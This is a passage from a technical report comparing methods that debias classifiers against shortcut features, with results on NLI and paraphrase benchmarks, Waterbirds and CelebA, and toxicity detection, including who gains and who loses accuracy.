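| Correct label | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Combined probability of the correct label | 91.4% | 7.2% |
| Loss in standard training | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Loss in product-of-experts training | 0.09 | 2.63 |
| Learning signal in standard training | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Learning signal in product-of-experts training | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The learning signal is the gradient on the correct label's score, which equals 1 minus the probability that enters the loss. Standard training gives the two pairs the same signal, but product-of-experts training gives the hard pair almost eleven times as much as the easy one. During training, the main model can stay uncertain about the easy pair with almost no increase in loss. At test time the bias model is removed, and this uncertainty leads to mistakes on easy pairs.

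The method assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They added one marker that usually matched the label and another that showed when the first was random. Training replaced a bias towards the first marker with a bias against it. Where that marker was random, the debiased model gave an average probability of 22.5% to the label the marker indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have given it 33%.

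### What Jeon and colleagues gained and lost

Jeon and colleagues changed the bias model because they found that a classifier trained on all the labels at once learns shortcuts slowly and with too little confidence. They train a small yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label and combine the experts' outputs into *p_b*. Each expert's training emphasises the easy examples of its own label and the hard examples of the others. The main model then trains on the product-of-experts loss plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss.

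Adding an ordinary loss can protect in-distribution accuracy, but it may reduce the gain on the challenge set. In a FEVER experiment from *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), product-of-experts training alone lowered standard accuracy from 85.6% to 82.0% and raised challenge accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%. With the ordinary loss added, standard accuracy was 85.3% and challenge accuracy was 57.9%.

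These are Jeon and colleagues' main results, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Standard test, before and after | Challenge set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% → 82.7% | HANS: 62.4% → 72.6% |
| FEVER | 85.6% → 85.6% | FEVER Symmetric: 63.1% → 68.1% |
| QQP | 91.0% → 86.8% | PAWS: 33.5% → 58.1% |

Debiasing therefore lowers in-distribution accuracy by zero to about four points. On a mixture of MNLI and HANS pairs, debiasing would reduce total errors if more than 15% of the pairs came from HANS. For a mixture of QQP and PAWS pairs, the break-even share of PAWS is also about 15%.

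Developers can also choose a smaller loss in MNLI accuracy if they accept a smaller gain on HANS. When Jeon and colleagues trained the bias experts for 2,000 steps, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.8% and HANS accuracy rose to 68.0%. With 10,000 steps, the figures were 83.3% and 71.0%.

### A loss inside the HANS average

The shortcut gives the right answer on the entailment half of HANS, so those pairs are majority examples even though they belong to a challenge set. Jeon and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two halves and for three kinds of word reuse. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis rearranges or selects words from the premise. In the subsequence pairs, it copies consecutive words, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the constituent pairs, it copies a complete grammatical unit, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the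 actor ran".

| HANS pairs | Undebiased BERT | Debiased BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lexical overlap | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Entailment, subsequence | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Entailment, constituent | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 52.4% | 83.7% |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 17.8% | 45.2% |

The ten-point gain on HANS as a whole combines a 25-point gain on non-entailment with a loss of almost six points on entailment. Each half has 15,000 pairs, so the debiased model makes about 3,750 fewer errors on non-entailment and about 880 more on entailment. Its error rate on entailment pairs with lexical overlap rises from 0.5% to 11.6%.

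This redistributes accuracy between groups, but the groups are kinds of sentences, so nobody suffers discrimination when the model gets more entailment pairs wrong.

### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that their product-of-experts model's loss of in-distribution accuracy on MNLI came largely from examples the bias model could solve. Adding the bias model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the poor HANS results.

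Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps the easy examples in training but trains the model to make less confident predictions on them. First, a "teacher" with the same architecture as the final model learns the task by standard training. A bias model supplies β, the probability it gives to the correct label. The method raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to add up to 1. The final model learns to reproduce these softened probabilities.

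Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. If the shortcut solves the example, so that β is 0.9, the targets become about 42%, 31% and 27%. If β is 0.1, they stay close to the originals, at about 93%, 5% and 2%. The teacher's most probable label still has the highest probability in both cases, so the final model still learns an answer for the easy example.

Confidence regularisation worked as intended on MNLI, where accuracy stayed at 84.3% while HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, about as much as with product of experts. FEVER accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.4%, and accuracy on the two versions of its challenge set rose by about two points each. The method did not avoid the loss of accuracy on QQP, where Utama and colleagues report duplicates and non-duplicates separately.

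| Question pairs | Undebiased BERT | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP duplicates | 88.4% | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| QQP non-duplicates | 92.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| PAWS duplicates | 96.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |
| PAWS non-duplicates | 9.8% | 49.9% | 19.8% |

Product of experts gained 40 points on PAWS non-duplicates and lost 26 on duplicates. Confidence regularisation lost only six points on duplicates but gained only ten on non-duplicates. Part of the apparent improvement in understanding may be a general tendency to answer "not duplicate". Together with BERT's overall score of 33.5% in Jeon and colleagues' experiment, these figures imply that just over a quarter of PAWS pairs are duplicates. A program that always answered "not duplicate" would therefore score more than 70%, well above the 58.1% of Jeon and colleagues' debiased model.

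Utama and colleagues blame the make-up of QQP. Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of its training examples correctly, and their bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. The softened targets for QQP are therefore mostly close to uniform, which leaves the final model little to learn from.

A later comparison found a small loss of accuracy even where the original experiment had found none. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) tested nine existing methods on the same three tasks, again with BERT-base, and all nine lowered in-distribution accuracy on every task. Confidence regularisation lowered it by 0.2 points on MNLI and 0.4 on QQP, both within the variation between runs, but by 1.3 on FEVER, where Utama and colleagues had reported a gain. The paper's own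 method blends the internal representation of each majority example with that of a minority example that has the same label. It lowered in-distribution accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points per task and raised average challenge accuracy from 50.7% to 67.1%.

### Adding counterexamples

If counterexamples are scarce, developers can add more. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. A simpler model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI. It could not represent the information needed to replace the shortcut, so the new examples mostly removed a useful cue.

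The added examples can also create a new shortcut. In another test, McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the additions, including passive premises that entail their hypotheses, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 100% to 0%. The additions still included passive premises that don't entail their hypotheses, so the model had probably learned that a passive premise never does.

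### Larger language models

Larger models depend less on these shortcuts but still use them. With standard training, the largest model Korakakis and colleagues tested, T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, scored 78.9% on HANS and 51.2% on PAWS. Their method raised the scores to 84.5% and 65.1%.

Pretraining appears to matter as well as model size. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited sentences to remove a suspected shortcut while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten shortcuts they found in MNLI, while RoBERTa, which is similar in size but has stronger pretraining, relied on six. A variant of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and RoBERTa's by 4.1, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of standard training.

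Evidence from instruction-tuned models is less direct. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3% on HANS when prompted with a few examples. That is close to chance, but the overall score does not show whether word overlap caused the errors. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to judge inferences more accurately when the two sentences shared more words, but this correlation could have other causes.

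Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on MNLI, FEVER, QQP and a toxicity dataset. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the model was more accurate on examples where the shortcut worked than on those where it failed. To narrow this gap, they split the change that fine-tuning made to the weights into components and kept only the largest 5–20%. The gap shrank by 23–68%, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

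That accuracy figure comes from test sets that weight the groups equally, so the majority's loss can be larger than the figure indicates. With two equal groups, the majority's accuracy is the average plus half the gap. If the average stays the same and the gap falls from 20 points to 12, the majority loses four points and the minority gains four. If the average also falls by two points, the majority loses six and the minority gains two.

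Debiasing has come with gains on other reasoning tasks. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on 100 examples of causal or logical reasoning. Their method splits each prediction into two steps to keep associations from pretraining out of the answer. These models beat both conventionally fine-tuned models and larger ones, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. The debiasing experiments described here stop at 7 billion parameters, so they do not show whether the most capable current models would lose any accuracy.

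## Experiments on image benchmarks

On image benchmarks, debiasing greatly improves accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy and usually lowers average accuracy by a few percentage points. On one of the two most common benchmarks, however, developers can get most of that improvement by adjusting the decision threshold of an ordinary classifier.

### The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers sort the images in Waterbirds into four groups by bird type and background, and those in CelebA into four groups by hair colour and gender. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes.

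| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 180 |

The Waterbirds test set shows half of each kind of bird on each background, so researchers usually estimate in-distribution accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training images. CelebA's test set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set, so it doesn't need this correction.

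In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can raise its average accuracy by treating a male face as evidence of dark hair. Dark-haired women count as minority examples even though they are the largest group. Blond men are the only scarce group, and the test set has 180 of them, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

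### Who gains and who loses on CelebA

*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) compared eight ways of training ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on CelebA. These are five of the results, averaged over three runs. Class reweighting gives more weight to the rarer label, blond, and ignores gender.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of the four groups | Average accuracy |
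|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 55.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.1% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 92.0% | 93.2% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 54 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with a larger network, ResNet-50, where worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 88.9% and average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The gain depended on strong regularisation or early stopping. With ordinary settings, the network memorised the training images, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

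Just Train Twice gained less accuracy and lost more, and whether it beats standard training depends on the proportions of groups in the test data. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that on CelebA, with groups weighted as in the training data, standard training reached 95.3% accuracy and Just Train Twice 87.8%. When all four groups counted equally, Just Train Twice reached 85.0% and standard training 81.2%.

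The average also doesn't show which groups lose accuracy. Seo and Han's three figures for each method and the group sizes allow a rough estimate, if we assume that blond men have the lowest accuracy and that dark-haired men and women have about the same accuracy.

| Test group | Standard training | Group DRO | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women and men (17,302) | about 98% | about 93% | about +900 |
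| Blond women (2,480) | about 79% | about 93% | about −340 |
| Blond men (180) | 34.5% | 88.4% | about −100 |

By this estimate, total errors rise by about 460, and the accuracy loss falls on dark-haired people of both sexes. Blond women gain 14 points, even though they are majority examples. Group DRO has mainly made the classifier more likely to predict "blond".

This also makes the answer "blond" less reliable. By the same estimate, about 12% of the photographs that the standard classifier labels blond show dark-haired people, compared with about 32% for group DRO. *Change is Hard* (2023) reports a similar conflict on several benchmarks. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a classifier's answers for a class that are correct.

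### Moving the threshold after training

If debiasing mostly makes a classifier readier to answer "blond", a developer could try the same change on a finished classifier. Seo and Han call their version class-specific scaling. It involves no retraining and takes a few seconds:

1. Collect the classifier's score for each class on a set of validation images whose groups are known.
2. Multiply the scores for each class by a constant, and try many values of the constant.
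3. Keep the constants that give the best result on a chosen target, such as worst-group accuracy.
4. Multiply the scores of new images by the same constants, and pick the class with the highest result.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.7 for dark hair and 0.3 for blond. Multiplying the dark score by 1 and the blond score by 3 gives 0.7 and 0.9, so the answer changes to blond. When the two scores add up to 1, this is the same as lowering the threshold for "blond" from 0.5 to 0.25.

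In Seo and Han's main table, scaling raises the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 34.5% to 82.8% and gives an average accuracy of 95.8%, but these two results come from different classifiers, because Seo and Han tuned the scaling constants separately for each column. Their supplementary results report both accuracies for each classifier. The one tuned for the worst group scored 82.1% on that group and 92.2% on average. The one tuned for average accuracy scored 95.8% on average but only 45.0% on the worst group.

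Even so, the ordinary classifier with a moved threshold beats Just Train Twice by seven points on the worst group and by more than two on average. It also beats Learning from Failure by a wide margin on the worst group, with almost the same average. Group DRO is still ahead by about six points on the worst group and one on average, so training with group labels improves accuracy in a way that moving the threshold does not. Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling does not teach a network debiased features, and suggest that existing training methods may not either.

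Scaling needs group labels only for a small set of validation images. With 1% of CelebA's validation set, which would contain about two blond men, worst-group accuracy still averaged 79.2%, although it varied widely between runs.

Scaling helps less on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6% and left the average unchanged at 97.2%. The group sizes may explain this. In CelebA, the scarce group has the rarer label, so shifting predictions towards "blond" helps it. In Waterbirds, each label has a scarce group, so shifting predictions towards "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but harms landbirds on water. Group DRO reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with an average of 95.8%.

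### A single score for the trade-off

Because a classifier's worst-group accuracy depends so much on its threshold, Seo and Han propose robust coverage, a score that covers all thresholds. For each minimum average accuracy from 0% to 100%, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that any threshold achieves while meeting that minimum. Robust coverage is the mean of these values, which equals the area under the trade-off curve between worst-group and average accuracy.

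Suppose that scaling lets a classifier reach 95% average accuracy with 40% on the worst group, 92% with 80%, or 90% with 85%.

| Minimum average accuracy | Best worst-group accuracy | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90% | 85% | 0.90 × 85 = 76.5 |
| 90–92% | 80% | 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 |
| 92–95% | 40% | 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 |
| 95–100% | None available | 0 |
| Robust coverage | | 79.3% |

On CelebA, coverage is 83.0% for standard training, 77.3% for Just Train Twice and 87.3% for group DRO. Just Train Twice has lower coverage than standard training even though its worst-group accuracy before scaling is 40 points higher.

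Robust coverage is a better guide to accuracy on the worst group than on the majority. In the example, 76.5 of the 79.3 points come from minimums of 90% or less, which few developers would accept on a task where ordinary training exceeds 95%. A classifier could have high robust coverage and still lose considerable accuracy on the majority at the threshold its developers choose.

### Scaling cluster by cluster

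Seo and Han's second technique, instance-wise scaling, is meant to ease the trade-off itself. It sorts the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal features, finds the best constants for each cluster, and applies them to new images that fall in that cluster. Images with similar backgrounds or faces may share a cluster, so the method can shift the threshold in different directions for different kinds of image.

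Seo and Han report that this improves both worst-group and average accuracy. They again tune separately for each column of the main table, so the claim has to be checked against the supplementary results, where both accuracies in each pair come from the same classifier.

| Classifier | CelebA, worst group / average | Waterbirds, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5% / 95.5% | 76.3% / 97.2% |
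| With class-specific scaling for the worst group | 82.1% / 92.2% | 81.6% / 97.2% |
| With instance-wise scaling for the worst group | 87.2% / 91.5% | 89.3% / 94.1% |
| With instance-wise scaling for the average | 44.1% / 95.8% | 77.6% / 97.5% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% / 93.2% | 88.0% / 95.8% |
| With instance-wise scaling for the worst group | 90.0% / 93.5% | 90.8% / 96.0% |

Instance-wise scaling lowered the standard classifier's average accuracy by 4.0 points on CelebA and 3.1 on Waterbirds when Seo and Han tuned for the worst group. When they tuned for average accuracy, both average and worst-group accuracy rose, but the average gained only 0.3 points on each dataset, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed below 50%. Group DRO improved on both measures, by 1.6 to 2.8 points for the worst group and 0.2 to 0.3 on average. These average gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

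A variant uses a second classifier to sort the images by gender, then fits separate constants for each gender. On CelebA, it raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training to 88.5%, about the same as group DRO, but it makes the decision depend directly on a person's apparent gender.

### Comparing hundreds of models

A loss of average accuracy after debiasing seems to conflict with the finding that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models that differed in type, size, training time and amount of data. They tested each model on data like its training data and on shifted data, such as newly collected photographs, foggy images or satellite pictures from later years.

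For most distribution shifts, models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies lay almost on a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation on a new test set for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 98.4% on satellite images. The relationship did not always hold. On tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

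Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points, and the shift scales the centres of the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and adds a push in a random direction. With many features, a linear classifier's transformed accuracy after the shift is close to α/γ times its transformed accuracy before. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to about 82% and one with 95% to about 88%, so the better classifier is still more accurate.

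The proof assumes that the direction of the push is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shortcut benchmark breaks this assumption because its test data change the feature the classifier relies on.

For *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models per dataset on a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority examples and tested them on an equal mixture. In datasets with shortcuts, including Waterbirds, the models' majority and minority accuracies lay on a curve, and on part of that curve minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose. The curve remained after the probit transformation, which produced a straight line in datasets where the minority was merely rare.

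Two hypothetical models show how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can diverge. In this example, in-distribution accuracy is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, and out-of-distribution accuracy weights each by 0.5.

| | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 70.0% |
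| Model B | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |

The two averages move in opposite directions when the minority loses between one and nine points for each point the majority gains. Liang and colleagues strengthened only the correlation between the label and the shortcut, keeping the number of images and the size of each group fixed. The curve bent more as the correlation grew, and it also appeared among models trained with group DRO.

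Wrong training labels can produce a nearly inverse relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that memorised every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two rose together when the labels were clean or when the networks did not fully memorise the noisy ones.

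They attribute this to networks memorising wrong labels through features unrelated to the task, so a shift in those features causes errors. More data may not help, since it also brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. A shortcut alone did not reverse the relationship between the two accuracies in their experiments. However, Liang and colleagues found a range where out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, without adding label noise, so noise is probably not the only cause.

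These findings are compatible with the trade-off because the models in such studies differ in quality. A better network can recognise birds or hair colour more accurately in every group, which raises both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. For a given network, moving the threshold or reweighting the groups mostly raises accuracy for some groups while lowering it for others. The two accuracies can therefore rise together across thousands of models, even though debiasing any one model lowers accuracy for the majority.

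Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that developers who choose a model by in-distribution accuracy will miss the best out-of-distribution models when the two are inversely related. Liang and colleagues found that a method that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from how often models agree with each other overestimates it when shortcuts are present, because the models make the same mistakes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods still fail on shifts of this kind.

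### Newer methods on the old benchmarks

Newer training methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) compares published results for models selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. On Waterbirds, CPT, a 2024 method, reaches 93.5% on the worst group and 96.3% on average, compared with 86.5% and 90.2% for group DRO. On CelebA, CPT reaches 92.0% and 93.2%, compared with 88.3% and 93.1%. Its CelebA average is still about two points below what standard training reached in the experiments of Seo and Han and of Sagawa and colleagues.

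Small differences between such tables mean little. Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds is 90.2% in this comparison, 93.5% in Sagawa and colleagues' and 95.8% in Seo and Han's. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of standard training ranges from 20% to 84% across the settings tested on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The choice of groups can also decide whether debiasing helps. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built a version of CelebA in which gender went with hair colour in 95% of the images in one set, either smiling or unsmiling people, and in 80% of the images in the other. A classifier that relied on gender would therefore do better on the 95% set, although smiling was not the cause. They tried four debiasing methods with up to 15 ways of grouping the images, on CelebA and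 three other datasets. Some groupings gave much better results than standard training, and others gave worse results. They conclude that a gap between two groups is not a sufficient reason to debias with those groups.

Even with the right groups, debiasing methods may lose accuracy if the makeup of those groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group shifted.

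*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) creates the missing minority examples. One model finds attributes that often occur with a label, such as "woman" with "young", and another edits the photographs, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The system adds the edited images to the original ones, so all the majority examples stay in the training data.

### Large pretrained models

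Many developers now start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from web images and captions, and train only a small classifier on its output. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing methods for this set-up on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. UrbanCars is a vehicle-recognition task with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the vehicle.

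| Classifier on CLIP features | UrbanCars, overall / worst group | Waterbirds, overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.2% / 38.7% | 88.5% / 73.7% |
| RoboShot | 72.4% / 8.1% | 83.5% / 63.6% |
| PRISM | 61.5% / 3.2% | 83.0% / 64.8% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8% / 11.3% | 85.4% / 70.6% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 90.6% / 81.2% | 89.4% / 80.0% |

RoboShot and the two versions of PRISM use a language model to name likely shortcuts, then remove the matching directions from CLIP's features. All three lowered both accuracies on both datasets. The two PRISM versions did better when given the true UrbanCars shortcuts, but still worse than no debiasing. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the background and object directions overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use, and that the removal also destroys information about the vehicle.

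Their own method does not require anyone to identify the shortcut. It looks for pairs of training images from different classes that CLIP places close together. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of such pairs share a background, an object or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a transformation that pushes these pairs apart and pulls dissimilar images of the same class together. Both accuracies rose, but the overall figure for UrbanCars comes from test data without the training correlation, so it does not measure in-distribution accuracy.

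Results for individual groups are more informative. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), a correction to CLIP's predictions raised accuracy on the two hardest Waterbirds groups, while accuracy on the usual pairings of bird and background held steady or improved. Results on CelebA have been less favourable. *SegDebias* (2025) reports a slight fall in average accuracy for every method that debiases CLIP at test time, and attributes it partly to blond women making up 49% of the test set. That explanation is inconsistent with the group sizes, since blond women make up 12% of the test set and dark-haired women 49%.

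Models that answer questions about images show the trade-off too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary questions and questions where a shortcut misleads. As the share of the latter rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on them and less accurate on ordinary questions.

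## Toxicity classification

Online platforms use toxicity classifiers to find comments that they may want to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. These classifiers often flag harmless comments for using a word or dialect that is common among comments labelled toxic. Correcting this protects the people who write such comments, but it can let more abuse through, sometimes against their own communities.

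### Identity words and dialect

People who attack a group often name it, so the names of frequently attacked groups correlate with toxic labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) introduced Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Crowdworkers judged 8% of the comments toxic, but 15% of those that mention men and 28% of those that mention gay people. A classifier can therefore lower its average error by treating "gay" as a sign of abuse, although most comments that mention gay people are not toxic.

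Toxic labels also correlate with African American English, a variety of English common among African Americans. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied 86,000 tweets, of which annotators had marked 32,000 as toxic. The correlation between the toxic label and a tweet's estimated probability of being in this dialect was 0.41.

An identity word can carry real information about whether a comment is toxic, which is why Khani and Liang's classifier missed more abuse when they masked such words. But the link between dialect and toxicity comes at least partly from wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators rated tweets in African American English as less toxic once the researchers had pointed out the dialect. Correcting those labels need not make a classifier worse at finding abuse.

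### Who bears each error

A false positive harms the author, whose harmless comment may disappear, while a false negative harms the people a toxic comment attacks and others who read it. Debiasing that makes a classifier less sensitive to the word "Muslim" protects people who write harmlessly about Muslims, but it may expose Muslims to more abuse.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in five commercial moderation services in 2024. The table shows three of them on two datasets. Half the comments in each dataset were toxic. One dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements, and its toxic half insults groups indirectly, mostly without slurs.

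| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, toxic missed | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, toxic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Google's service and Perspective API, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, made opposite errors on Civil Comments. Their different thresholds explain part of this, but not all of it, because Amazon's service kept both kinds of error below 10%.

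Toxicity classifiers can produce both false positives and false negatives for the same group. Hartmann and colleagues found that the moderation services they tested tended to flag harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and also missed indirect hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

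### Debiasing against swear words

Zhou and colleagues tested whether debiasing methods developed for sentence pairs also worked on toxic tweets. They trained RoBERTa-large with a variant of Clark and colleagues' product of experts, in which the bias model was a classifier that only counted swear words.

They also tried filtering the training data, which requires no list of suspicious words. One filter tracked how confident a model was in the correct label during training, and kept the third of the tweets that were hardest for the model. A model should be able to classify fewer of these tweets with a shortcut.

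| Training | Overall accuracy | False positives, tweets with swear words | False positives, tweets with neutral identity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| Debiased against swear words | 89.7% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| Random third of the data | 94.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| Hardest third of the data | 94.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% |

Debiased training cut the false positive rate on tweets with swear words by 21 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. Filtering maintained accuracy and reduced false positives on tweets with identity words, but it barely reduced them on tweets with swear words.

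Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from abuse that the debiased classifier misses. Of the 12,893 tweets in the test set, 3,236 contain swear words, and the published scores imply that at most about 250 of these are harmless. By this estimate, the debiased classifier wrongly flags at most 55 fewer harmless tweets with swear words and misses roughly 550 additional toxic ones. The missed tweets are majority examples, but the people harmed are those the tweets insult, whatever group they belong to.

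Debiased training improved the classifier's score on a test in which swearing did not indicate toxicity. Filtering did not improve the score, and every model did poorly. The test had 3,000 handwritten sentences, including 300 toxic ones with hardly any swear words, such as an insult about how French people smell.

### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing the labels to reduce dialect bias. They used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

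The next table compares this approach with two others. F1 combines the share of toxic tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The last two columns come from a separate sample of 12,000 tweets whose authors reported their race.

| Training | F1 | False positives, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
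| Standard | 92.3% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Debiased against dialect | 92.3% | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third of the data | 92.6% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 91.6% | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Correcting the labels reduced false positives on African American English by about four points and F1 by 0.7 points. It also lowered the share of flagged tweets for both groups of authors, so there is no sign that the improvement disadvantaged white authors. However, the sample has no toxicity labels, so the last two columns don't measure how many flags were wrong.

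Zhou and colleagues also distrust the labels in the test set, so even the small loss of F1 may not be real. The annotators saw each tweet without the surrounding conversation or any information about its author. They appear to have missed the hostility in a tweet aimed at white people, and may have marked another as toxic only because it contained a mild swear word. Relabelling changed the training data but not the test data, so a model can still score higher by reproducing the annotators' prejudice.

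Zhou and colleagues present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English and the model could add toxic language of its own. They recommend human translation and annotators who speak the dialect.

Another experiment on the same collection of tweets did shift errors towards white-aligned English. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, used adversarial removal of dialect. They sorted tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful, and balanced the training data so that both dialects had the same mix of categories.

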